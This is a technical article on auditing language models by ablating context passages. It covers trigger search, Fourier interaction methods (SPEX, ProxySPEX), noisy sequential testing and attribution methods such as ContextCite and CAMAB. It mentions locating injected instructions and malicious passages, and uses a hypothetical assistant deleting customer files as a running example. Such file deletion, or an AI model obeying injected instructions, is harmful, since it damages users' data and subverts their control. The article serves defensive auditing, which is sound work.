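Finding a minimum trigger can take an impractical number of tests, even for a monotone behaviour. Gupta and Manoj prove this with a family of cases. In the version with 200 passages, any six passages produce the behaviour, no four do, and exactly one set of five does. A "no" on five passages rules out only that set, so finding the right one with a probability above one half takes at least half of C(200, 5) tests, or about 1.27 billion.

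Prefix search would return a trigger of five or six passages here in at most 56 tests. Running the billion tests would shorten that trigger by at most one passage. In other contexts the difference can be larger, and a search can return a long trigger when one passage would have been enough. The auditor can rule out single-passage triggers with 200 tests, but would need 19,900 to rule out pairs by testing each one.

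Computer scientists have also studied the problem for models whose internals are known. They usually look for a "sufficient reason", a set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is NP-complete for decision trees. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder. Even checking a proposed answer is difficult for these networks, because the other features can take so many values. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) includes a proof that turns the hitting-set problem into a search for a small explanation, which connects this difficulty to removal sets.

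Removing text is an easier case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) defines a version in which features outside the chosen set take one fixed baseline value, similar to an auditor replacing removed units with a placeholder. Checking a set then takes a single run of the model, but there are still too many sets to check them all.

A weaker requirement can make the search harder. An auditor might only want a set of units that preserves the behaviour in at least 90% of cases when the remaining text varies as it does in some dataset. Adding a unit to such a set can lower the percentage below 90%, so the property isn't monotone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that for neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a subset-minimal such set unless P = NP.

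Finding all the triggers has its own literature, where it is called learning a hidden hypergraph. A hypergraph is a set of points with "edges" that can each join any number of them. Here the points are the units and the edges are the subset-minimal triggers. One application is in chemistry, where a laboratory mixes several chemicals at a time to find which combinations react.

Suppose there are s triggers of at most r units each, with s larger than r. Bshouty's survey gives a lower bound, due to Dana Angluin and Jiang Chen, on the order of

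rs log n + (2s/r)^(r/2)

queries. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, give algorithms that come close to it. Leaving out constant factors, three triggers of two passages among 200 need about 46 + 3 queries. A hundred triggers of ten passages would need more than three million.

The second term comes from cases like the following. Suppose 20 passages are divided into five groups of four, and any two passages from the same group produce the behaviour. Another, hidden trigger consists of one passage from each group. A test that includes two passages from the same group always gives "yes", so it reveals nothing about the hidden trigger. Only tests with exactly one passage per group help, and each rules out just one of 4^5 = 1,024 possibilities.

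Restrictions on how triggers overlap can also reduce the number of queries needed. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) shows that if no unit belongs to more than one trigger, about n log⁵ n queries are enough, however large the triggers are. This is an advance in theory, but the log⁵ n factor makes it impractical for 200 passages.

In practice, the auditor therefore depends on the context having few triggers, or only small ones. Either is plausible for injected instructions and single false facts, but less so for something like a hostile tone, which could build up over dozens of passages. Sending all the tests at once also means more tests are needed. For triggers of two units, the number grows on the order of nearly s³ log n instead of s log n.

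### SPEX: measuring how units combine

An auditor with thousands of queries to spend can estimate how the units combine instead of searching for one trigger after another. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this for inputs of up to about a thousand units. They replace the yes-or-no test with a numerical score, such as how probable the model finds its original answer when part of the input is missing. They then write the score as a sum over sets of units:

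f(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

This is the Fourier expansion of f, and F(T) is the coefficient of the set T. The term for T changes sign whenever one of T's units is added to or removed from S. If we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, only four of the 256 coefficients for the original handbook are non-zero. They are ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for {1}, −¼ for {8} and ¼ for {1, 8}.

The method relies on this sparsity, and there is fair evidence that interactions in language models are sparse too. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that the vast majority were close to zero. Kang and colleagues used about 82 coefficients on average to model a classifier's score for film reviews of more than a thousand words.

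Random ablations could reveal the coefficients, but working out which of the 2^n sets are responsible would take far too much computation. SPEX avoids this by designing the ablations like an error-correcting code:

1. Draw b random patterns of kept and removed units, combine them in all 2^b ways, and query the model on each result.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 2^b scores. This gives 2^b sums, and each coefficient falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.
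3. To identify the set T behind a large sum, repeat the queries with chosen units flipped from kept to removed or back. The coefficient changes sign if the flip involves an odd number of T's units. For {1, 8}, flipping passage 1 reverses the sign, and flipping both passages leaves it alone.
4. Read T from the pattern of signs. The flips come from a BCH code, a standard tool of digital communications, and they identify T as long as its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5.
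5. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look again, since other sums may now contain only one large coefficient.

Using three such designs side by side takes about 3 × 2^b × t log₂ n queries, which the auditor can send all at once. For 200 passages, this is 1,968 queries when b is 4 and 31,488 when b is 8, the value used in the main experiments. For the eight-passage handbook, even the smallest design has 1,008 queries, nearly four times the number of subsets (256).

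Kang and colleagues tested the fitted formula on 10,000 new random ablations of each input and measured R², the share of the variation in the score that it predicted. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² was 1.00, compared with 0.83 for LIME, a method that gives each word a separate score. For reviews of more than 1,024 words, the formula scored 0.71 and LIME 0.59. On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles, the formula scored 0.63 and LIME 0.53 for inputs of 64 to 127 sentences. Interactions between parts matter here, but the formula leaves much of the variation on long inputs unexplained. The models were small, with at most three billion parameters.

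In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations only list the parts that matter and don't show how they combine. The match is therefore weak evidence that the three sentences interact.

A case study with a trick question found something close to suppression. The runaway trolley in the question is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time, and SPEX linked the error to a four-way interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Removing a sentence about the physical strain of pulling the lever raised this to 20.8%, even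 though the sentence gave another reason not to pull it.

### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with fewer queries

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for most audits. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using another regularity. In a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, when a set of units interacted strongly, its smaller subsets usually did too. If a set's coefficient was among the strongest, on average more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one unit also had coefficients among the strongest.

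Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure well. Each tree splits on one unit and then another, so it can detect a pair after first detecting one member. ProxySPEX queries the model on random subsets, fits the trees to the scores, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's queries to reach the same R² on those two tasks. Their wider comparison used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries, or roughly 3,100 to 12,200 for n = 200 passages. Even at the maximum, on most of the four tasks SPEX had too few queries to beat a method that gives each unit a single score, while ProxySPEX beat that method on all four.

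An AND has the hierarchy that ProxySPEX needs, because {1}, {8} and {1, 8} all have nonzero coefficients. The handbook with the divided table lacks this hierarchy because {4, 5} has a coefficient of 1/8 but {4} and {5} have coefficients of zero. A tree therefore gains nothing by splitting first on either passage. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did poorly when the large interactions had no smaller ones inside them.

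Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can reuse the same queries to estimate and correct the difference. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction becomes noisy for large sets. For interactions of up to k units, they recommend the correction only with fewer than 30 units or far more than n^(k−1) queries, where n is the number of units. With 200 passages and three-way interactions, that means far more than 40,000 queries.

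Measuring interactions between parts sometimes isn't worth the extra queries. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, components inside the model, that matter for arithmetic. A method that scored each head separately did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX, which also models interactions, did with 500. The comparison is a little unfair to ProxySPEX, because the original ProxySPEX work used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments.

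### From an interaction to a trigger

A large coefficient is evidence that some units affect the score jointly, averaged over random contexts with about half the text missing. It doesn't follow that those units are a trigger, let alone a minimal one. This is easiest to see after converting the Fourier coefficients into an AND expansion, where each term counts only if all its units are present. The coefficient of a set T becomes

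a(T) = (−2)^|T| × Σ F(R), summed over all sets R that contain T.

In the table, x₁ is 1 if passage 1 is present and 0 otherwise, and so on.

| Handbook | Single removals that stop the behaviour | Subset-minimal triggers | AND expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 8 | {1, 8} | x₁x₈ |
| Passage 4 also works alone | None | {4} and {1, 8} | x₄ + x₁x₈ − x₁x₄x₈ |
| Passage 6 suppresses, unless 5 is present | 1, 5, 8 | {1, 8} | x₁x₈ − x₁x₆x₈ + x₁x₅x₆x₈ |
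| Passages 4 and 5 are halves of a table | 1, 4, 5, 8 | {1, 8} | x₁x₈ − x₁x₄x₈ − x₁x₅x₈ + 2x₁x₄x₅x₈ |

The largest coefficient in the table, 2, belongs to {1, 4, 5, 8}, the misleading set on which ddmin got stuck. Negative coefficients are ambiguous too, because they can come from redundancy or suppression. The coefficient of {1, 4, 8} is negative because either passage 4 or the pair {1, 8} is enough to produce the behaviour, and the coefficient of {1, 6, 8} is negative because passage 6 suppresses it. Testing each set once distinguishes the two causes, since {1, 4, 8} produces the behaviour and {1, 6, 8} doesn't.

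If the coefficients were exact and the empty context gave "no", the auditor could identify the subset-minimal triggers as the sets that have a non-zero coefficient and contain no smaller set with one. This is unreliable with estimated coefficients, because calculating them from Fourier coefficients multiplies errors by 2^|T| for a set T, or 32 for a set of five. Kang and colleagues estimate the Fourier coefficients first because noise affects them less.

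Large triggers are also hard to detect. A random half of the context contains all of a five-unit trigger only once in 32 times, and each of the trigger's Fourier coefficients has a magnitude of 1/32. A ten-unit trigger would be almost impossible to detect against the noise of a real model.

SPEX and ProxySPEX are therefore better for shortlisting units than for identifying the trigger. The auditor can query the model with only the units that appear in the strongest interactions. If the behaviour appears, ddmin or prefix search can shrink the shortlist in a few dozen tests, which adds little to the thousands of queries already made. The auditor can also use the fitted formula to predict, without further queries, which other sets might produce the behaviour, and then test the most likely ones to look for a spare trigger.

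## Judging each test when the model's output is random

Every search so far has relied on a subset giving the same answer each time. In practice, the assistant might delete the customer files on four calls out of five with the same handbook in front of it. Let r(S) be the behaviour's rate on a subset S, meaning the probability that one query on S shows the behaviour. The test then becomes

f_p(S) = yes exactly when r(S) ≥ p

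where p is a threshold that the auditor chooses. The earlier definitions carry over. A trigger is 1-minimal at threshold p if its own rate is at least p and removing any single unit brings the rate below p.

The threshold p has to lie between the rate on the full context and the background rate, which is the rate with none of the units present, so the auditor should measure both before the search. The choice of p also affects which units survive. If removing a passage lowers the rate from 80% to 60%, a search with p = 50% will drop that passage even though it contributed. It therefore helps to report rates along with the trigger.

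### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking it at random from the likely candidates. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, identical queries can give different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers batch requests. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

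*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how batch size affects the output of small open models. In one model, moving a text from a batch of one to a batch of 32 changed the most probable token at only 62 of 32,640 positions, and at all 62 the top tokens were nearly tied. But a long answer has many positions, and one changed token can alter everything after it. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed between the two batch sizes. A change in training lowered this to 38.1%.

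The effect also depended on the length of the input. At 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested made any numerical difference, while at 384 tokens batches of 8 and 16 did. Those lengths are specific to one model and one graphics card, but an auditor changes the length with every deletion, so output that looks repeatable at full length may start to vary after a cut.

Fixing the random seed doesn't help with this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Some models don't accept a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say the same can happen with Claude Haiku 5.5. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), each model graded the work of 23 students five times. All five scores agreed for 65.2% of students with gpt-4.1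 at temperature zero, and for 13.0% with gpt-5, whose minimum temperature was 1.

It is usually better to query the model with the application's own settings and estimate how often the behaviour occurs than to make the output deterministic. If the application runs at temperature 1 and the behaviour occurs on 30% of calls, the single output at temperature zero may never show it. Repeats at temperature zero are also poor evidence about the rate, since they may all do the same arithmetic in the same order. An auditor who runs the model on their own server can switch on a deterministic mode, but this can slow the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its mode.

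The auditor should check that the sampling settings take effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro gave identical action sequences in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, until the experimenters also changed a second sampling setting. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can also replace a model without changing its name. Rerunning the full context occasionally during a long search would reveal a large shift in behaviour.

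### How errors add up

Suppose the true trigger produces the behaviour 80% of the time, and any subset without the complete trigger produces it at the background rate of 5%. With one query per test, the auditor misses a true trigger 20% of the time. Taking the majority of five queries is much better, because at least three of the five show the behaviour with probability

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

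A 94.2% chance of a correct result per test is still too low for a search. Over 15 tests on subsets that all contain the trigger, the chance of no error is 0.942¹⁵, or about 41%. With single queries, it would be 3.5%.

A real search does somewhat better, because a subset without the trigger passes the majority test only 0.12% of the time. In the handbook, ddmin with a cache runs 16 tests, of which four should return yes and 12 no. The chance that all 16 are right is about 78%.

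The auditor can choose the number of repeats per test by starting from the chance of error they will accept for the whole search. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of m tests is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates, so an error rate of at most α/m per test keeps the total at or below α. For 15 tests and a total of 5%, each test may be wrong at most one time in 300. The bound also covers searches that choose each test from earlier results. Until its first wrong answer, such a search follows the same path it would take if every test were right, so only the tests on that path have to be right.

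If a test counts as positive when at least four of nine queries produce the behaviour, both kinds of error stay below one in 300. A simple majority needs 17 queries per test to reach that target, because its 50% cutoff is much closer to the 80% rate with the trigger than to the 5% rate without it. The lower cutoff reduces the search from 255 queries to 135.

For a rough estimate with other rates, let g be the distance from the cutoff to the nearer of the two rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then guarantees that

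ln(m/α) / (2g²)

queries per test are enough. The formula is cautious, giving 21 for the example where nine will do, but it describes the scale well. Four times as many tests need only about five more queries each, while halving the gap between the rates quadruples the number. A behaviour that occurs on 30% of calls, against the same background of 5%, needs about 60 queries per test. Rare behaviours are therefore expensive to trace, and a subset whose rate is almost exactly p can't be settled at any reasonable price.

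### Stopping early when the answer is clear

Nine queries are more than necessary for a subset that gives the same answer every time. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the example, a yes is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely from a trigger as from a subset at the background rate. A no is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely from a subset at the background rate as from a trigger.

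1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each yes, multiply the score by 16. After each no, divide it by 4.75.
3. Answer yes if the score reaches 299, and no if it falls to 1/299. These limits correspond to an error of one in 300 either way.

A test can stop after three yeses with at most one no, or after four noes in a row. About four fifths of tests end within four queries.

| Rule | True trigger passes | Background passes | Queries per test |
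|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 80% | 5% | 1 |
| Two out of two | 64% | 0.25% | At most 2 |
| Three out of three | 51% | 0.01% | At most 3 |
| Three out of five | 94% | 0.12% | At most 5 |
| Four out of nine | 99.7% | 0.06% | At most 9 |
| Sequential | 99.8% | 0.06% | 4.0 on average for a trigger, 4.7 for the background |

Fifteen sequential tests therefore take 60 to 70 queries on average. The fixed rules can also stop early, once the remaining queries can no longer change the verdict. This does not reduce accuracy, and the three-out-of-five rule then takes between three and four queries on average.

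As with a judge's mistakes, a false yes does more harm than a false no, because the search never restores a needed unit that it has removed. Wald's test can therefore use a lower maximum rate for false yeses. With maximums of one in 1,000 for a false yes and one in 20 for a false no, the limits become 950 and about 1/20. Accepting a cut now takes at least three yeses, but two noes in a row are enough to reject one. A subset without the trigger then needs between two and three queries on average. Most tests in the handbook should return no, so rejecting cuts quickly saves queries where the search uses most of them.

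A cache should store the number of yeses and noes for each subset, so that later queries can add to the counts. If it stores only the verdict, a false no for a subset becomes permanent.

### Binary search with unreliable answers

Prefix search looks for the shortest prefix that produces the behaviour. When outputs are random, it looks for the point where the behaviour's rate crosses p, assuming that the rate never falls as the prefix grows. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies this problem using a row of biased coins, sorted by their chance of landing heads. Its algorithm returns two neighbouring coins and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the range between their chances of heads comes within ε of p. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the exact crossing point, because the coins on either side of it may be nearly identical. The number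 of flips grows with log n / ε², where n is the number of coins.

The obvious method is to repeat each step of an ordinary binary search until its error probability is below δ/log₂ n, which keeps the total below δ by the union bound. In 2007, Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg published a search that backtracks when later results contradict earlier ones, along with a second method based on weights. Both are better than repetition in theory, but Gretta and Price estimate that large constant factors make them worse for any list that could exist in practice. Even the better of the two would overtake repetition only if the list's length were a number with about a hundred billion digits.

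Gretta and Price's own method uses most of its queries for a Bayesian search. It starts by giving every possible crossing point the same probability, then queries the median and updates the probabilities after each answer. With the rates in the example, a yes on the first 100 of 200 passages means the crossing point is in that half with probability 94%, and a no means it is in the other half with probability 83%. The next query is at the new median, so if the first answer was wrong, later answers gradually move the search back to the correct half. In their experiments with ε = 0.1, this method used fewer queries than repetition on lists of at least 1,000 items, and 2.3 times fewer on a list of a billion. For 200 passages, plain repetition with early stopping is a reasonable choice.

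The capacity formula in their paper also gives a lower limit on the number of queries. At rates of 80% and 5%, one query provides at most 0.48 bits of information, compared with up to one bit for a perfectly reliable test. Finding one crossing point among 200 therefore takes at least about 16 queries. Eight sequential tests would take about 35 queries.

### Group tests with unreliable answers

The same limit applies to group testing. Finding five responsible passages among 200 takes at least 32 reliable tests, or about 65 single queries at these rates for a dependable search. Using the sequential rule to repeat each of the splitting method's 37 tests would take roughly 150 to 175 queries.

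The likely errors depend on the context, and Aldridge and colleagues cover several noise models. Results may flip at a fixed rate in both directions, or only negative results may turn positive. In the dilution model, each defective item in a group can fail to register, so a group with several of them is more likely to test positive. This suits an OR in which each extra copy of an injected instruction gives the model another chance to obey it. Another noise model allows for unreadable results, which are similar to unresolved tests. The theory of group testing is still less complete for noisy tests than for reliable ones.

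The earlier design with 120 random groups cleared a passage after a single negative group, which is unsafe when the output is random. A more tolerant rule, noisy COMP, uses the share of a passage's groups that test positive. Suppose the behaviour is an OR and each passage joins each group with probability 1/6. About half of a harmless passage's groups then test positive, because other passages often trigger the behaviour, compared with 80% of a responsible passage's groups. Telling the two apart for all 200 passages, with about a 5% risk of any mistake, takes roughly 600 groups. These can all be tested at once, but that is a lot of queries for the time saved.

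An adaptive Bayesian search makes better use of its queries. *High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Group Testing* (Hellsten, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) uses one to find which inputs of a resource-intensive function matter. The search assigns probabilities to the possible sets of active items and chooses the next group to test by how much information it is expected to provide. Because n items have 2^n possible sets, the search tracks only a weighted sample of them. An auditor would need to supply the sensitivity (how often a group with a responsible unit tests positive) and the specificity (how often a group without one tests negative). For an OR at the rates above, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 95%. For an AND, these values are swapped, because a positive result then means the behaviour has stopped.

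### Provisional cuts and three verdicts

An auditor can also accept cuts on little evidence and check them later. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies this approach to lifts and robots whose simulated failures varied from run to run. The cautious version runs every reduced input 30 times. The faster version runs each input just once and provisionally keeps the cut if the failure appears. If the failure doesn't appear, it runs the full 30-run check. When an input fails that check, the search goes back through its saved inputs until one passes. It also checks the final input before returning it.

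Their full check compares each reduced input with the original, so small drops in the failure rate can't add up unnoticed. If the original fails in 80% of runs, the reduced input has to fail in about 70%. They don't claim that the result is 1-minimal.

For a language model, it makes sense to use the extra queries to recheck accepted cuts, because there are few of them (only four in the handbook search). Running ten fresh queries on each and requiring at least five yeses would reject a real trigger 0.6% of the time. A subset that produces the behaviour only at the background rate would pass less than 0.01% of the time. If a check fails, the auditor returns to the last set that passed.

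Fixed "k out of n" rules are simpler to run. *promptmin*, an open-source tool for shortening prompts, offers a strict mode (for example, all three runs must reproduce the failure) and a looser one (for example, three out of five must). The strict rule almost never accepts a bad cut, but in the running example it rejects about half of the good ones, so the final prompt tends to be longer than necessary.

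Besides "unresolved", Alfageeh and colleagues use the verdicts "preserved", for a match that repeats on a second run, and "lost", for when the model fails to return usable formulas. The search continues from the shorter prompt only if the verdict is "preserved". A sequential test produces the same three verdicts if the auditor caps it at, for example, 12 queries and calls a subset unresolved when the score has reached neither limit by then. The search then keeps the unit it was trying to remove, and the auditor can retest that unit at the end with more queries.

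### Why the final rate needs fresh queries

The success rate measured during a search tends to overstate a trigger's reliability because of selection bias. The search tries many subsets and keeps those that pass, which favours lucky ones. Suppose a subset triggers the behaviour 50% of the time and passes if the behaviour appears in at least three of five queries. It passes half the time, and when it does, the behaviour has appeared in 69% of its queries on average.

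The remedy is to discard the search results and estimate the rate from new queries of the final trigger. *promptmin* has an option for a final check like this, and reports the result as "best effort" if the failure doesn't reproduce. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each of their shortened prompts ten more times. At temperature zero, the prompts for four of the six models reproduced the original formulas every time. At temperature 0.5, the prompts for only three models did, although every prompt had passed the repeated check during the search. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would any other source of instability. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of only about 74%.

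If 24 of 30 fresh queries return yes, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. The auditor should alternate these queries with new ones on the full context, so that a change in the model or the server affects both. The rate can really be higher on the reduced context. Valle and colleagues found that reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, and they attributed this to the removal of parts that added random variation. Deleting a passage that sometimes suppresses the behaviour would have the same effect in a prompt.

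The claim that each unit is necessary also needs to be checked with fresh queries. For a trigger of four passages, this means querying each of the four subsets of three passages again and reporting how often each one triggers the behaviour, alongside the rate for all four passages.

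## Scoring the parts of a long context before an exact search

When outputs are random, a reliable test takes four or five queries, and in a long context each query is long. Suppose a context has 200 passages of 100 words, and two of them together cause the behaviour. Prefix search needs at most 24 tests, or roughly 110 queries, many of which contain half the context or more. ddmin may need twice as many. Sending the model each passage on its own takes 200 queries, but together they contain about 20,000 words, the same as one query on the full context. An auditor who pays by length can therefore roughly rank the passages cheaply, then search the promising ones first.

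Ranking passages by score doesn't guarantee that the top ones form a minimal set. The five highest-scoring passages may include some that don't matter, or leave out one that does and so fail to produce the behaviour on their own. Scores are best used to decide which passages to test first in an exact search.

### Four ways to score a unit

Let v(S) be a number that measures how strongly a subset S produces the behaviour, such as the probability that the model gives its original answer. A yes-or-no test also works, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

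**Single-unit scoring** sends each unit alone:

score(i) = v({i})

**Leave-one-out** removes each unit from the full context:

score(i) = v(U) − v(U∖{i})

**The Shapley value**, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of adding a unit to every possible subset R of the others:

score(i) = Σ_R [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)]

The weights make a unit's Shapley value equal to the average change in v when the auditor adds that unit, taken over all orders of adding the units one at a time. Computing this exactly requires v for all 2^n subsets, so in practice the auditor averages over a few random orders, using about n queries for each.

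**A linear fit** removes random subsets and looks for weights that predict the results:

v(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ_{i∈S} wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the score of unit i.

The table gives the exact scores for three versions of the eight-passage handbook, using a yes-or-no v. The linear fit gives all 256 subsets equal weight. Passages missing from the table score zero.

| Handbook | Single-unit | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit |
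|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: needs 1 and 8 | All zero | 1 and 8: 1 | 1 and 8: 1/2 | 1 and 8: 1/2 |
| Passage 4 also works alone | 4: 1 | All zero | 4: 2/3; 1 and 8: 1/6 | 4: 3/4; 1 and 8: 1/4 |
| Passage 6 suppresses, unless 5 is present | All zero | 1, 5 and 8: 1 | 1 and 8: 5/12; 5: 1/4; 6: −1/12 | 1 and 8: 3/8; 5: 1/8; 6: −1/8 |

Single-unit scoring misses the pair, and leave-one-out misses every relevant passage when the context contains a spare trigger. The other two methods find all the relevant passages in each version, but need many more queries to do so reliably.

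### When the model returns only text

Most published methods set v to the probability, or log-probability, of the original answer. To compute this, the auditor needs an API that can score a given text, as well as report the probabilities of words the model has just generated. Many closed models offer neither feature, but there are several substitutes for v.

The auditor can use the judge's verdicts to score the units. Estimating a rate for every unit this way takes many queries, since even ten queries determine a rate only to within about 30 percentage points. A linear fit works better because it can use a single verdict per random subset, so every further query can test a new subset.

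Another option, used by Wang and colleagues, is to replace the probability with the BLEU score between the new output and the original, which measures the word sequences they share. With GPT-4o-mini and an instruction injected three times, their method found 90% of the malicious passages, about the same as with models whose probabilities they could read. BLEU suits their target, a short wrong answer. It is less suitable for a refusal or a long report, which can show the same behaviour in completely different words.

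Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect prompts and responses from the closed model and train a substitute network to judge how well the sentences of a response fit those of a prompt. They then train a smaller network to pick out the influential prompt sentences without querying the closed model. They describe the method as observational, not causal. Because it learns which prompts and responses usually go together, I expect it to be weakest on the unusual behaviour that leads to an audit.

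The auditor can also compute the scores on an open model and hope that the closed one behaves similarly.

### ContextCite: a line through random ablations

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear approach of LIME, an older method for explaining predictions, to language model contexts. It keeps or drops each sentence with equal probability, records the probability p of the original answer, and repeats this for a few dozen random subsets. It then fits a linear model to log(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike p, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1.

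They fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

Σ (observed − predicted)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so most weights are exactly zero. The method can then fit more weights than there are observations, provided few sentences matter. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method can also score parts of the context by their effect on a single sentence of the answer, which helps when only one line of a long reply is strange.

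With 32 ablations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method did as well as or better than leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on question answering and news summaries. When the researchers planted prompt injections, it ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time.

Like SPEX, a linear model has trouble with triggers that need many parts at once. If a trigger needs five sentences, there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations contains all five. Every yes-or-no verdict would then be the same, and the regression would have nothing to fit. Using probabilities instead of verdicts helps only if an incomplete trigger already makes the answer somewhat more likely.

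### CAMAB: choosing each ablation from the results so far

ContextCite chooses all its subsets before seeing any results. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, keep the linear model but choose each subset in light of the earlier ones. Their method, CAMAB, uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying uncertain options against reusing good ones:

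1. Start with a normal distribution over the possible weights.
2. Draw one random set of weights from it.
3. Query the model with the units whose drawn weights are positive.
4. Update the distribution with the average log-probability per token of the original answer, then return to step 2.

The final scores are the means of the weights. To compare methods, Pan and colleagues removed the top-scoring sentences and used BERTScore to measure how similar the new answer was to the original. A lower score is better. These are the results of removing the top three sentences with Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP is based on Shapley values.

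| Task | Method | 20 queries | 40 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CAMAB | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| | ContextCite | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 |
| | SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| TyDi QA | CAMAB | 0.392 | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| | ContextCite | 0.474 | 0.468 | 0.458 |
| | SHAP | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.379 |
| News summaries | CAMAB | 0.526 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| | ContextCite | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
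| | SHAP | 0.532 | 0.483 | 0.478 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP was largest at 20 queries and on questions that depend on a few facts. On HotpotQA, CAMAB with 40 queries beat SHAP with 60. The two were nearly equal on news summaries, and SHAP had caught up on TyDi QA by 60 queries. In 78% of 200 further HotpotQA examples, human annotators had marked CAMAB's top sentence as supporting the answer, compared with 68% for SHAP.

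CAMAB needs log-probabilities, and Pan and colleagues leave models that return only text as an open problem. They also warn that the method can settle on a poor solution when the results are noisy. This seems likely to happen when the input contains a spare trigger. In the handbook, passage 4 triggers the behaviour alone, and passages 1 and 8 trigger it together. Once passage 4 has a clearly positive weight, nearly every query includes it, so the behaviour appears whether or not passages 1 and 8 are there, and the method would learn little more about the pair.

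### Filtering with a smaller model

A few hundred queries are far too few to score each word of a 6,000-word context individually. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first uses a small open model to score paragraphs with LIME, keep the highest-scoring ones, and then do the same for the sentences inside them. The expensive model then scores individual words, but only those in the sentences that were kept. The rest of the document stays in place throughout.

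The test used yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, with GPT-4o as the expensive model. Removing up to 100 of the top-scoring words lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.48 on average, almost as much as the 0.49 drop when GPT-4o also did the filtering. Scoring all the words at once gave a drop of 0, both with 1,000 samples from GPT-4o and with 10,000 from the small model. The same zeros appear for a second expensive model and a second dataset. Such uniform results are suspicious, but a plausible explanation is that the samples are spread over thousands of words and so provide almost no information about any one of them.

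Because the rest of the document stays in place, the scores show which words matter given everything else. Removing a phrase may change nothing if another clause in the contract says the same thing.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out in a similar way. On HotpotQA, a small model could discard half of the context and still keep 90% of the sources that mattered to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. They also score whole paragraphs before sentences. This works if removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97. The approximation would fail for a paragraph that states the decisive fact twice, because either statement is enough on its own (an OR).

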